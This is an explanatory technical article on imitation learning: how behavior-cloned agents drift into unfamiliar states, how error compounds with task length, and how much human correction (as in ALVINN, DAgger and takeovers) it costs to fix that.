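# The cost of human correction when agents trained by imitation drift away from what the expert showed them

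## What happens when an agent trained by copying an expert acts on its own?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from examples of someone else doing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters and robot arms, and language models learn to write in the same way, by predicting the next word of existing text. The method suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Most adults can steer a car along a country road, but few could write a formula that scores steering so well that a program maximizing the score would drive safely. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) attribute the method's wide use to this convenience and to the reduced need for trial and error.

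An agent that copies an expert almost perfectly can still fail when it acts on its own, because small errors can take it into situations the expert never showed it. Suppose a car has learned from recordings of a careful driver who makes no mistakes and keeps to the middle of the lane. In a bend, the car turns the wheel slightly too little and ends up half a meter to the right. No recording shows the road from there, so the next steering command is closer to a guess. A bad guess moves the car further right, where the view is even less like the recordings, and a few seconds later the car is on the grass.

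The standard remedy is to bring the driver back and ask what the car should have done where it went wrong. How much human work this takes depends on how fast the errors grow, what kind of help the person gives, and what counts as work.

### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation in which an agent chooses an action. For the car, this is the camera image and perhaps the speed. A language-model agent's state is the whole history so far, including its instructions and everything it has written or done. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If the rule involves chance, it assigns a probability to every action. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. A ten-minute drive with five steering commands a second has a horizon of 3,000.

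The *expert* is whoever supplies the actions to copy. It can be a person, a program or a stronger model, and it need not be the best possible performer: Foster and colleagues allow any policy at all in that role, since the learner's aim is only to do as well as its teacher. A *reward* is a number that grades each step, for instance 1 while the car is on the road and 0 while it is off. Writing J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects in an average run, the learner's *shortfall* is

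J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ),

with πᴱ for the expert's policy and πᴸ for the learner's. If the expert stays on the road for all 3,000 steps and the copy manages 2,400 on average, the shortfall is 600. The learner never sees these rewards. They exist so that somebody else can judge the result.

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to turn recordings into a policy. It splits each recorded run into pairs of a state and the expert's action, then fits a model that predicts the action from the state. The most basic version picks the policy that disagrees with the expert on the fewest recorded steps. A common alternative is to minimize the logarithmic loss, log(1/π(a|s)), which is large when the policy π gives a low probability to the action a that the expert took in state s. Both are ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to sort photographs and filter spam, and neither needs anything from the expert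 after the recording session.

### Where the guarantee lapses

A supervised learning model that errs on 1 in 100 examples in a fair test will err on about 1 in 100 later, provided the later examples come from the same source as the earlier ones and do not depend on each other. A program that sorts photographs can meet these conditions, because mislabeling one picture has no effect on the next, but a driving policy cannot, because each steering command helps to determine the next camera image.

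*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) distinguishes the loss that behavior cloning minimizes, which is averaged over the states the expert visits, from the loss that matters when the learner drives, which is averaged over the states the learner visits. The difference between those two sets of states is *covariate shift*. Because of it, a 1 percent error rate in the middle of the lane implies nothing about how the policy steers with two wheels on the verge. If a mistake takes the policy there, it will probably make another. This is *compounding error*, and in the worst case it makes the expected number of mistakes grow with the square of the horizon.

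More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player's laps on a floating track that karts can fall off. Adding laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed the policy little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting free after stopping against one.

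The shift does more damage when the learner controls more of its own input. The same researchers trained a model to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue, so only a small part of each input came from the model itself. The model got 83.6 percent of characters right when trained with the correct previous letters and 85.5 percent when trained with its own guesses. The gain is real, but the kart that kept falling into space shows a much larger effect of the shift.

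### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University encountered the problem of the drifting car long before this theory existed. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along roads. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained it on simulated road images, but these took hours of computing to generate, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads had trouble with a sharp real bend. He then trained the network to copy a human driver instead. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five internal units and produced a steering direction across 30 output units. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the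 person's steering. Afterwards, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

He saw at once that the network would get no examples of how to recover after straying, because a good driver stays near the center of the road. The driver could have supplied examples by swerving on purpose. But someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve and on again for each return, or the network would have learned to swerve too. Swerving in traffic would also have been dangerous.

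In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau instead made the missing examples by computer. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, to show the road as it would look from a van in the wrong place. A formula gave the right steering for each view, assuming that the van should head back to the point the person had been steering toward. These fourteen extra examples per image required no human time.

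This correction took about as little human effort as any can, and it worked because the geometry was simple: a nearly flat road, a camera at a known height and angle, and one obvious way back. For a robot hand that has made a mistake halfway through folding a shirt, or a language-model agent that has already written much of a badly designed program, nobody has a formula for the right next step, so a person has to supply it.

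A milder kind of covariate shift also affected ALVINN. One network was trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right and drove well in that direction. In the other direction, it swerved from side to side, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. The testers had caused this shift by turning the van around, and recordings of good driving in both directions would have covered it. But no number of such recordings would cover the drift toward the verge, because they contain no examples of it.

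### Putting the expert back in the loop

The states that a half-trained policy will reach depend on the policy, so the only way to find them is to run it. In *interactive imitation learning*, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for the states the learner reached, and training continues with these examples added to the earlier ones. Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DAgger. After 15 rounds of one lap each on the floating track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

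The correction itself can take several forms, and they ask different things of the person.

The car drives itself, and the expert later goes through the recording and writes down the right steering action, or *label*, for some or all of the frames. The expert can also label live, using a disconnected steering wheel. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people do this badly because they steer by feeling how the car responds, and a disconnected wheel gives no response.

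The agent drives until a measure of its own uncertainty or risk crosses a threshold, then requests help from the expert. Each request is called a *query*. The expert doesn't have to look at every state, but the method works only if the measure is high when the agent needs help. If the policy is wrong but confident, the agent sends no query and the expert has no chance to correct it.

In a takeover, an *overseer* (a human expert who watches the agent at work) takes the wheel when the car looks unsafe and gives it back once the danger has passed. The period of human control is called an *intervention*. Kelly and colleagues' method records labels only during interventions, when the person has full control and the car responds normally. They add that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

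With a **veto**, the overseer blocks an action without replacing it, as when a person refuses a language-model agent permission to delete a file. A veto can prevent harm as well as a takeover can, but the agent learns less from it. Ruling out one action reveals the right one if there are only two, but leaves 29 possibilities for a system like ALVINN, which had 30 steering directions. A veto is close to what *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classes as evaluative feedback, a judgment of how well the agent is doing. Such feedback gives limited guidance about the best action, so the agent has to find it by exploring.

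The timing of human feedback also affects what can be learned from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "corrections" for improvements made afterwards and "interventions" for those made while the agent is acting. Only a correction leaves the agent's complete original run available for comparison. Some interventions are surely unnecessary, but nobody can say for certain which, because an overseer who takes the wheel never learns whether the car would have straightened up by itself. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the choice between expert labels, requests from the robot and human takeover as a trade-off among coverage, safety and expert effort.

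### Four ways to count the cost

Effort is the awkward term in that trade, because researchers measure it in at least four units.

Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. A recorded drive is one unit, and so is a run by the learner in which the expert has labeled every state. This unit makes sense when each session is expensive to arrange and its length matters little.

In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) measure the expert's work in individual labeled states, and this choice of unit affects which training method comes out cheaper. They define the *cost ratio*, C, as the cost of one interactive label divided by the cost of one recorded state-action pair. They expect C to be at least 1, since judging an unfamiliar situation takes more effort than continuing to drive. They note that a short takeover may cost less than labeling each of its states separately.

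*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) counts how often control passes between human and robot, on the grounds that frequent switching demands concentration and tires people. It measures how long each intervention lasts separately. *I3L* (2026) likewise separates the number of takeovers from their duration and from the share of the run under human control. The separation matters because four takeovers of six seconds yield as many labels as one of 24 seconds, but require the overseer to notice trouble four times instead of once.

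Time spent watching counts as human effort, because an overseer who may have to take control must pay attention throughout, including the long stretches when nothing happens. Gao and colleagues would also count preparation, resets, faults and maintenance.

In the same ten-minute drive of 3,000 states, the overseer takes over four times for six seconds each, which produces 120 labels at five commands a second. After more training, the car makes the same trip with a single six-second takeover. The table compares these invented drives with an expert labeling every frame of a recorded drive and an expert driving the route as a new demonstration.

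| | Early drive with takeovers | Later drive with takeovers | Every frame labeled afterwards | Fresh demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels | 120 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Interventions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes of human attention | 10 | 10 | 10 or more | 10 |

One run, 120 labels, four interventions and ten minutes are all correct measures of the early drive. From the early drive to the later one, labels and interventions fall by three quarters, while the person's time stays the same. If a minute of watching takes as much effort as a minute of driving, each label from the early drive takes 25 times as much effort as one from a fresh demonstration, and each label from the later drive takes 100 times as much. So C, which Li and Zhang treat as a constant for a given application, can rise as the agent improves. The labels may still be worth the effort,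 because they come from the edge of the road, which demonstrations don't cover.

A second of takeover also differs in cost from a second of demonstration. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Interventions cost more than demonstrations, relative to the length of an optimal run, for every one of them.

The experiments of Kelly and colleagues also show that measures of human effort can diverge. Their driving policy began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and then went through five rounds of human takeovers. Each round added about 2,000 labels except the last, which added fewer because by then the car was staying out of trouble. In both training and testing on the physical car, one person drove with a second set of controls while a safety driver, whose work the label count does not include, monitored the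 vehicle at all times.

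## How fast do small copying errors grow with the length of the task?

Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that, in the worst case, doubling the length of a task quadruples the total error. Newer results show that error can grow much more slowly, or not at all, when the learner picks among separate options, such as words or game buttons, but can grow exponentially when it sets a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle.

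### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Let the error rate ε be the chance that the copy disagrees with the expert in a state picked at random from the expert's runs. Let εₜ be the same rate at step t alone, so that the rates for the H steps add up to Hε. *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) gives a line-by-line proof of the following bound on the extra cost of the copy's own runs.

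1. Until its first mistake, the copy is in the same states the expert would be in, so the rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on apply to it. The chance that it has made a mistake before step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁, because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.
2. If the copy has made no mistake before step t, it can cost more than the expert at that step only by erring right then. This adds at most εₜ.
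3. If it has made a mistake, it could be anywhere, and the proof assumes the worst, a full unit of cost at step t. This adds at most ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁.
4. The extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. Adding up all H steps counts ε₁ H times, ε₂ H − 1 times, and so on. The total cannot exceed H × (ε₁ + … + ε_H), which is εH².

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound. In *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025) get almost the same figure, εH(H − 1)/2, by multiplying the chance of a mistake at step h by the H − h steps that remain.

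An agent that errs on average once in 1,000 steps completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 90 percent of the time. If it never recovers from an error, it gets about 4.9 steps wrong per run on average. If each error affects only the step on which it happens, the average is 0.1. For a 1,000-step task with the same error rate, the two averages are about 368 and 1. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Performance depends more on whether the agent can recover, which also determines how much interactive training can help.

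The loss can never exceed H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH². Once ε reaches 1/H, the bound equals H and no longer excludes any possible loss. For the ten-minute drive of 3,000 steering commands, that happens at an error rate of one in 3,000.

The assumption in step 3 is too pessimistic for many tasks, but nobody can improve the bound without assuming something more, because a small example reaches it exactly. Ross and Bagnell's example, as Sokolov presents it, has three states, which can be pictured as a driveway, a road and a ditch. The expert spends one step in the driveway and the other H − 1 on the road. The copy drives perfectly on the road. In the driveway it takes the wrong action with probability εH, which puts it in the ditch, where it takes the wrong action for the rest of the run. The expert is in the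 driveway for only one step in H and never in the ditch, so the copy's error rate on the expert's states is εH × 1/H = ε. The copy loses all H steps with probability εH, so its expected loss is εH². With the numbers above, one run in ten fails from the start and the average loss is 10 steps. This is twice the loss of a copy whose mistakes are spread evenly, because every failure begins at the first step, when the whole run can still be lost.

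Another example, due to Kääriäinen, shows that rapid growth doesn't require a ditch. A program labels each item in a sequence 0 or 1, using its own previous label as a clue. The true labels are all the same. The program repeats its previous label with probability 1 − ε and switches with probability ε, so one slip makes every label wrong until another slip puts them right. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes as

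H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε = 0.001, the program makes on average 4.7 mistakes in 100 items and 284 in 1,000, so a sequence ten times as long has about sixty times as many mistakes. The growth slows over still longer sequences because the program's error rate levels off at about half.

### Counting demonstrations instead of mistakes

Both examples assume a known error rate. In practice, a learner starts with n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights, and training determines the error rate. Foster and colleagues ask how the shortfall depends on n.

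The older analysis assumes *realizability*, meaning that Π contains a policy identical to the expert's. A candidate that fits all n demonstrations then has an error rate of order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidates. This number matters because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad policy that fits the data by luck. The error rate is multiplied by H, because a mistake can happen at any step of the run, and by R, the range of the total reward, which is the most that one spoiled run can lose. The result is R·H·log|Π|/n. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals H and the growth is again quadratic.

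Because the learner has whole runs to train on, Foster and colleagues can directly bound the share of runs that contain a mistake, instead of multiplying the average error rate by H, the number of steps. Only this share matters in the worst case, since a single mistake may be enough to ruin the whole run. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one run in ten contains a single mistake, or that one run in 1,000 is wrong from beginning to end. The old argument uses only the average, so it has to assume that the mistakes are spread over as many runs as possible.

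The argument is short if all the candidates are deterministic. Let p be the chance that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once in one of the expert's runs. The candidate fits n independent demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). For |Π| candidates together, the chance that any candidate with p above log(|Π|/δ)/n fits them all is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that training picks has a p no larger than that. In a share 1 − p of its runs it does exactly what the expert would have done, and in the others it loses at most R. The shortfall is therefore of order

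R·log|Π|/n,

and H does not appear in it.

Neural networks usually assign some probability to every action, so for them the logarithmic loss replaces exact agreement. Summed over a run, log(1/π(a|s)) is the logarithm of one over the probability that the policy takes all H of the expert's actions in turn, so minimizing it fits whole runs. The full proof replaces p with the Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs, which measures how much the two differ. Because a neural network has infinitely many possible settings, the proof also replaces log|Π| with a measure of the effective size of Π.

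With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, log|Π|/n is about 0.014. If each step is worth 1, the new bound on lost reward is about 1.4 for a run of 100 steps and 14 for a run of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The old bound is 138 for a run of 100 steps, which is useless because the run has only 100 to lose. The new bound still grows with H here, but only because a longer run has more reward to lose. If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing, R is 1 at any length, so the new bound does not grow with H.

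The driveway example is consistent with this. Suppose the copy takes the wrong action at one driveway in ten, and every demonstration begins at a driveway chosen at random. The chance that none of 50 demonstrations begins at one of the bad driveways is about half a percent. Such a policy has a low error rate per step, but a learner with a reasonable number of demonstrations is very unlikely to arrive at it.

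The bound has no explicit H, but log|Π| can depend on H. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, what it learns at step 7 also applies at step 8, and log|Π| need not grow with the length of the task. If it has a separate rule for each step, each chosen from a set Π₁, there are |Π₁|^H combinations, so log|Π| is H·log|Π₁| and the bound regains its factor of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reports a consistent result for learners that memorize an action for each of |S| states at each step. With N demonstrations, their shortfall is of order |S|H²/N, and no method of learning from the same demonstrations does better in the worst case. So the quadratic growth is real when every step has to be learned from scratch, but few modern systems work that way. A language model, for example, uses the same weights at every position in a text.

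Learning is slower when the expert's actions involve chance. A single disagreement no longer proves a candidate wrong, because the expert might have acted differently on another day, so the learner has to compare frequencies. The main part of the shortfall is then of order σ·√(log|Π|/n), where σ measures how much the total reward varies because of the expert's random choices and is at most R. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the example above, the shortfall could reach 12 percent of R instead of 1.4 percent. The horizon still matters only through R.

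Realizability, the condition that some candidate policy behaves like the expert, is harder to check than the other conditions. If a driver brakes on hearing a siren and the copy has only a camera, no candidate behaves like the driver, and the argument about ruling out the others fails. Ross and Bagnell's bound doesn't need realizability and holds for any policy with a measured error rate.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by training copies with the logarithmic loss at different horizons on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to walk, and on an Atari video game. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall on Walker2d did not depend on the horizon. On the Atari game it fell slightly as the horizon grew, probably because longer demonstrations contain more examples for fitting the same parameters. Two environments can't establish a general rule, but they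 show that one should not expect quadratic growth by default.

### When actions are continuous

The argument above relies on exact agreement, so it fits Walker2d poorly, because the robot's joints take continuous commands. If the expert's command is 12.3 and the copy's is 12.3001, they count as disagreeing. The copy will therefore be wrong at practically every step, which makes p practically 1, and the bound then allows total failure.

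Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with the easy problem of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with a slope of at most 1, from n exact samples. The error shrinks like 1/n, but the chance of predicting the value exactly stays at zero however large n is. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but it would also introduce an error that later steps can magnify.

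For continuous actions, then, the useful question is how much the system magnifies a small error. Control engineers call a system *exponentially stable* if the effect of a nudge shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, apart from a possible brief rise at the start, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues study a setting that seems about as forgiving as possible. The system is exponentially stable both when nobody steers (open loop) and when the expert steers (closed loop), and the expert is deterministic, with actions that change smoothly with the state.

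Even so, they prove that the copy's error can grow exponentially. For some families of such systems, a learner can use n demonstrations to reduce its average error on the expert's states to a small value εₙ. But for any training method that yields a smooth policy choosing each action from the current state, there is at least one system in the family on which the policy's error, when it runs by itself for H steps, is at least of order 1.05^H·εₙ, up to a fixed ceiling. At 1.05 per step, an error doubles about every 14 steps and grows 130-fold in 100. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, every 14 extra steps require twice as many demonstrations to offset that growth. The result also applies to methods that use the reward, such as offline reinforcement learning, if they learn only from the expert's runs.

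#### Two systems that look the same

In the proof, the learner sees demonstrations that don't distinguish between two possible systems. This is a little like watching someone back a vehicle perfectly straight without being able to see whether it has a trailer. Once the vehicle drifts, the right way to turn the wheel depends on whether there is a trailer, which the learner can't tell from watching a straight run.

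In the actual construction, the state has two coordinates. The demonstrations show how the expert responds to displacement in the second coordinate, and this response is the same in both systems. They never show a response to displacement in the first, because the expert never drifts that way. The learner therefore has to guess a, the strength of its own response to drift in the first coordinate. With one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies the drift by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. The drift dies out only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. That requires a to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2, so no value of a works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the drift grow by 19 percent per step in either system, and after 50 steps it is more than 5,000 times its original size.

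The experts avoid this problem because each knows its own system. The expert in system 1 uses a = −1.5, the expert in system 2 uses a = 0.875, and both eliminate the drift in a single step.

A learner that did nothing would also stay stable, but it would fail to do what the expert did. In system 1, the two coordinates influence each other in a way that brings the drift back under control. The expert's response to the second coordinate cancels that influence, so a learner that copies the response faithfully removes this protection but lacks the expert's means of correcting the drift. The drift starts in a separate part of the construction, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. That small error pushes the learner in the one direction the demonstrations don't cover.

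Like the car half a meter to the right of the lane, the learner here has drifted away from what the expert showed it, but its attempts to correct the error make it larger. In the quadratic argument, the damage per step has a limit, and a mistake at worst ruins the steps that follow.

The result is worse if the system is unstable without the expert's steering, like a stick balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow like 2^H, again up to a ceiling, for any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs. This holds even if the policy uses chance, remembers the past and changes abruptly. For a 20-step task, 2^H is more than a million.

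These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and they also require that the learner not know how the system responds to its actions. A learner with that knowledge could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. The Walker2d result shows that a continuous task need not behave like this. But experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues on their own hard example revealed a risk that applies more widely. As training went on, the copy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when acting for itself rose. Over long runs, the learned policies did worse than random commands. Anyone who judged the copy by recorded data would have concluded that it needed less and less help.

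### Ways around exponential growth

The 1.05^H result applies to policies that are smooth, react to the current state at every step, and use randomness, if at all, in the same way in every state. Robotics engineers often use policies that don't meet these conditions for other reasons, and this can help.

**Action chunking** means predicting several actions and carrying them all out before looking at the state again. Engineers adopted it to cope with slow models and to encourage planning. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that it also prevents exponential error growth if the system is stable without steering. In the two-systems example, the error grew because the learner reacted to its drift in the wrong way at every step. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the system's own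 stability shrinks the drift. If the chunks are long enough, the total error on the learner's own runs is at most a constant times its error on the expert's runs, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so short chunks can suffice.

The theorem applies only when the policy executes its predicted actions as a chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts eight actions, carries out one and predicts again. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, using 100 demonstrations from an already trained policy. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less.

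Chunking did very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal that is unstable without active control. Robot arms usually avoid this problem because their policies output target positions, which a fast low-level controller then tracks, so the policy is acting on a system that is already stable. Without such a controller, taking several actions without new observations lets the error grow uncorrected.

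Diffusion policies produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages. They are usually used because human demonstrators solve the same task in several ways, and a diffusion policy can represent all of these instead of averaging them. Simchowitz and colleagues found that these policies help even with a single deterministic expert. On the hard example, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain behavior cloning, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

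A one-dimensional case shows how randomness can help. Suppose the drift is multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or −1.5, and the learner, not knowing which, tosses a coin at each step to decide which one to counteract. A correct guess removes the drift completely. A wrong guess triples it, but the chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is less than one in 1,000, so large errors are rare but still occur. This matches a result by Simchowitz and colleagues, who prove that for a broad class of smooth random policies, the worst-case error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with extra demonstrations than the error on the expert's states does.

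**More widely spread demonstrations** address the cause of the problem, and for unstable systems some change to the data is the only option. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error of plain behavior cloning grows at most in proportion to H, rather than exponentially, if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in all directions and the expert keeps the system stable. Careful experts don't naturally produce such data, so Zhang and colleagues study a way to create it. A computer adds random disturbances to the expert's actions before they reach the machine, while the recording keeps the actions the expert intended.

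With noise injection, recording the expert's intended actions avoids the problem Pomerleau foresaw with deliberate swerves, because the machine causes the swerve and the data contains only the expert's response. On HalfCheetah, under the same strong disturbances, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones improved performance.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an even mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations keeps the error at most proportional to the task length H, provided that the expert keeps the system stable, even if it isn't stable by itself, and that the policies and the system are smooth. Random noise in all directions is enough because the system magnifies it most in the directions where the learner's errors would grow fastest, so the learner gets the most examples of recovery there. The undisturbed half matters because constant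 disturbance shifts the average path away from the expert's normal one, and a policy trained only on disturbed runs can inherit the shift. Under mild further conditions, the linear growth also fades with enough data.

On HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, noise injection performed about as well as methods such as DAgger that return to the expert repeatedly. It needed only one round of data collection, and nobody had to watch the learner fail. This result seriously challenges the idea that the learner's own runs are the only way to find out where it needs help.

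But the experts in these experiments were trained policies. A human expert would have to put up with a computer interfering with the controls during the task, and Pomerleau's objection to swerving in traffic still applies. Zhang and colleagues themselves doubt that uniform noise suits very dexterous robots. It also isn't clear what would count as a small random disturbance for an agent that writes software, since changing a single character can break a program or have no effect.

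The table shows how the loss grows with H under different assumptions. It also lists what stays fixed as H increases, because holding the error rate fixed is different from holding the number of demonstrations fixed. For continuous actions, "ceiling" means the error stops growing once it is large.

| Assumptions | Held fixed | Growth with H | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert; no recovery from mistakes | Error rate ε on the expert's states | Up to εH², never more than H | Ross and Bagnell |
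| Each mistake costs only its own step; error rate ε also holds on the learner's states | Error rate ε | εH | Ross and colleagues |
| Logarithmic loss; realizability; deterministic expert; same parameters at every step | Number of demonstrations | None if R is fixed, linear if R = H | Foster and colleagues |
| Logarithmic loss; realizability; deterministic expert; separate rule for each step | Number of demonstrations | Linear if R is fixed, quadratic if R = H | Foster and colleagues |
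| Logarithmic loss; realizability; stochastic expert; same parameters at every step | Number of demonstrations | None if R is fixed, linear if R = H, but the shortfall shrinks only like 1/√n | Foster and colleagues |
| Continuous actions; stable system unknown to the learner; smooth policy that reacts at every step | Error on the demonstrations | At least 1.05^H in the worst case, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
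| Continuous actions; system unstable without the expert; any method, ordinary demonstrations only | Error on the demonstrations | At least 2^H in the worst case, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions; stable system; long enough chunks of actions | Error on the demonstrations | None | Zhang and colleagues |
| Continuous actions; smooth system that the expert keeps stable; noise in half the demonstrations | Error on the mixed demonstrations | At most linear | Zhang and colleagues |

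## How many expert corrections are needed, and are they cheaper than more demonstrations?

In theory, an agent can learn from far fewer expert labels on its own runs than state-action pairs from recorded demonstrations, provided that an expert could recover from any wrong action with little loss. If one wrong action can ruin a run, corrections have no general advantage. Published results look contradictory partly because some researchers count whole runs and others count single labels.

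### DAgger, step by step

Ross and colleagues define DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round i, combine the learner with the expert. At each step, the expert's action goes to the controls with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Let this combination do the task once or several times.
4. Have the expert give the right action for every state along the way.
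5. Add these pairs to the dataset and keep all the earlier ones.
6. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning, and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in a final test.

The expert's share of control, β, usually starts at 1, so the first batch consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on, and the expert only labels. Letting the expert act a little in later rounds can make the labels more useful. In Super Mario Bros., the early policies were often stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with near-copies of the same situation. When β halved each round, the expert's occasional actions freed Mario, and the average distance per stage was slightly higher, at 3,030 compared with 2,980 for the simplest version. Learning was slower when β fell by only a tenth each round.

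Most of the human work is in step 4. Each lap of the floating kart track produced about 1,000 states, at five steering commands a second. The kart no longer fell after 15 laps, so reaching that point took about 15,000 labels, covering 50 minutes of driving. Falls were already very rare after five laps.

Step 7 often requires more labels because it involves testing each policy on its own states. Li and Zhang note that later methods avoid this by picking one of the N policies at random at the start of each run. The guarantee then applies to the average of the policies.

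### Why at least one of the policies must be good

When the learner trains on the states it reaches itself, the training data keeps changing because each new policy reaches new states. Ross and colleagues handle this with a result from *online learning*, the study of prediction problems that can change between rounds. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and then sees that round's loss function. Its *regret* is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. With a *no-regret* method, the regret shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate, even if an adversary chooses the loss functions.

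In DAgger, the loss for round i is the rate of disagreement with the expert in the states reached in that round. If the expert only labels states and never takes control, this is the policy's error rate when it acts by itself, which behavior cloning doesn't control. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N the average regret. The N policies then have an average loss of ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of them has a loss no higher than that. For example, if ε_N is 2 percent and γ_N is 1 percent, at least one policy disagrees with the expert on no more than 3 percent of the states it reaches itself.

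Step 6 is a method called Follow-the-Leader, which is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex. This roughly means that the loss is bowl-shaped, so one more batch of data moves the best policy only a little. A neural network's loss generally doesn't have this shape. The general guarantee also requires far more rounds than DAgger seems to need in practice. With only a few runs per round, it requires on the order of H² rounds, which is a million for a lap of 1,000 steps, while the kart needed 15. Gao and colleagues caution that the bounds depend on these assumptions and don't guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

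Low regret is of little use if ε_N is high. Under realizability, ε_N is zero because the candidates include the expert's own policy, which always matches the expert. Without realizability, the argument doesn't guarantee that ε_N is small. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, point out that ε_N is hard to evaluate, so a good regret bound may not imply an equally good result for a given amount of data.

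### Recoverability

A low error rate on the learner's own states doesn't yet mean a small shortfall, because a single error might be very costly. *Recoverability*, μ, limits that cost. Let Qᴱ(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on. A task is μ-recoverable if, for every state and every action,

Qᴱ(s, πᴱ(s)) − Qᴱ(s, a) ≤ μ.

To see where μ enters the bound, suppose the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. With t = 0 the expert drives the whole way, and with t = H the learner does. Moving the handover one step later changes just one action, which the learner takes in a state it has reached itself. If that action matches the expert's, nothing is lost. If it doesn't, the loss is at most μ, because the expert drives from then on. Adding up all H moves of the handover gives

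J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ) ≤ μHε,

where ε is now the learner's error rate on its own states. If n labels can reduce ε to order log|Π|/n, the shortfall is of order μH·log|Π|/n. The older analysis of behavior cloning has H² in place of μH.

μ depends on how well the expert recovers, so it can be small even when a cloned policy never recovers. Kääriäinen's labeling program keeps repeating a wrong label, but an expert who took over would label the next item correctly, so μ is 1. If its error rate on its own sequences were 0.001, the program would make one mistake per 1,000 items instead of 284.

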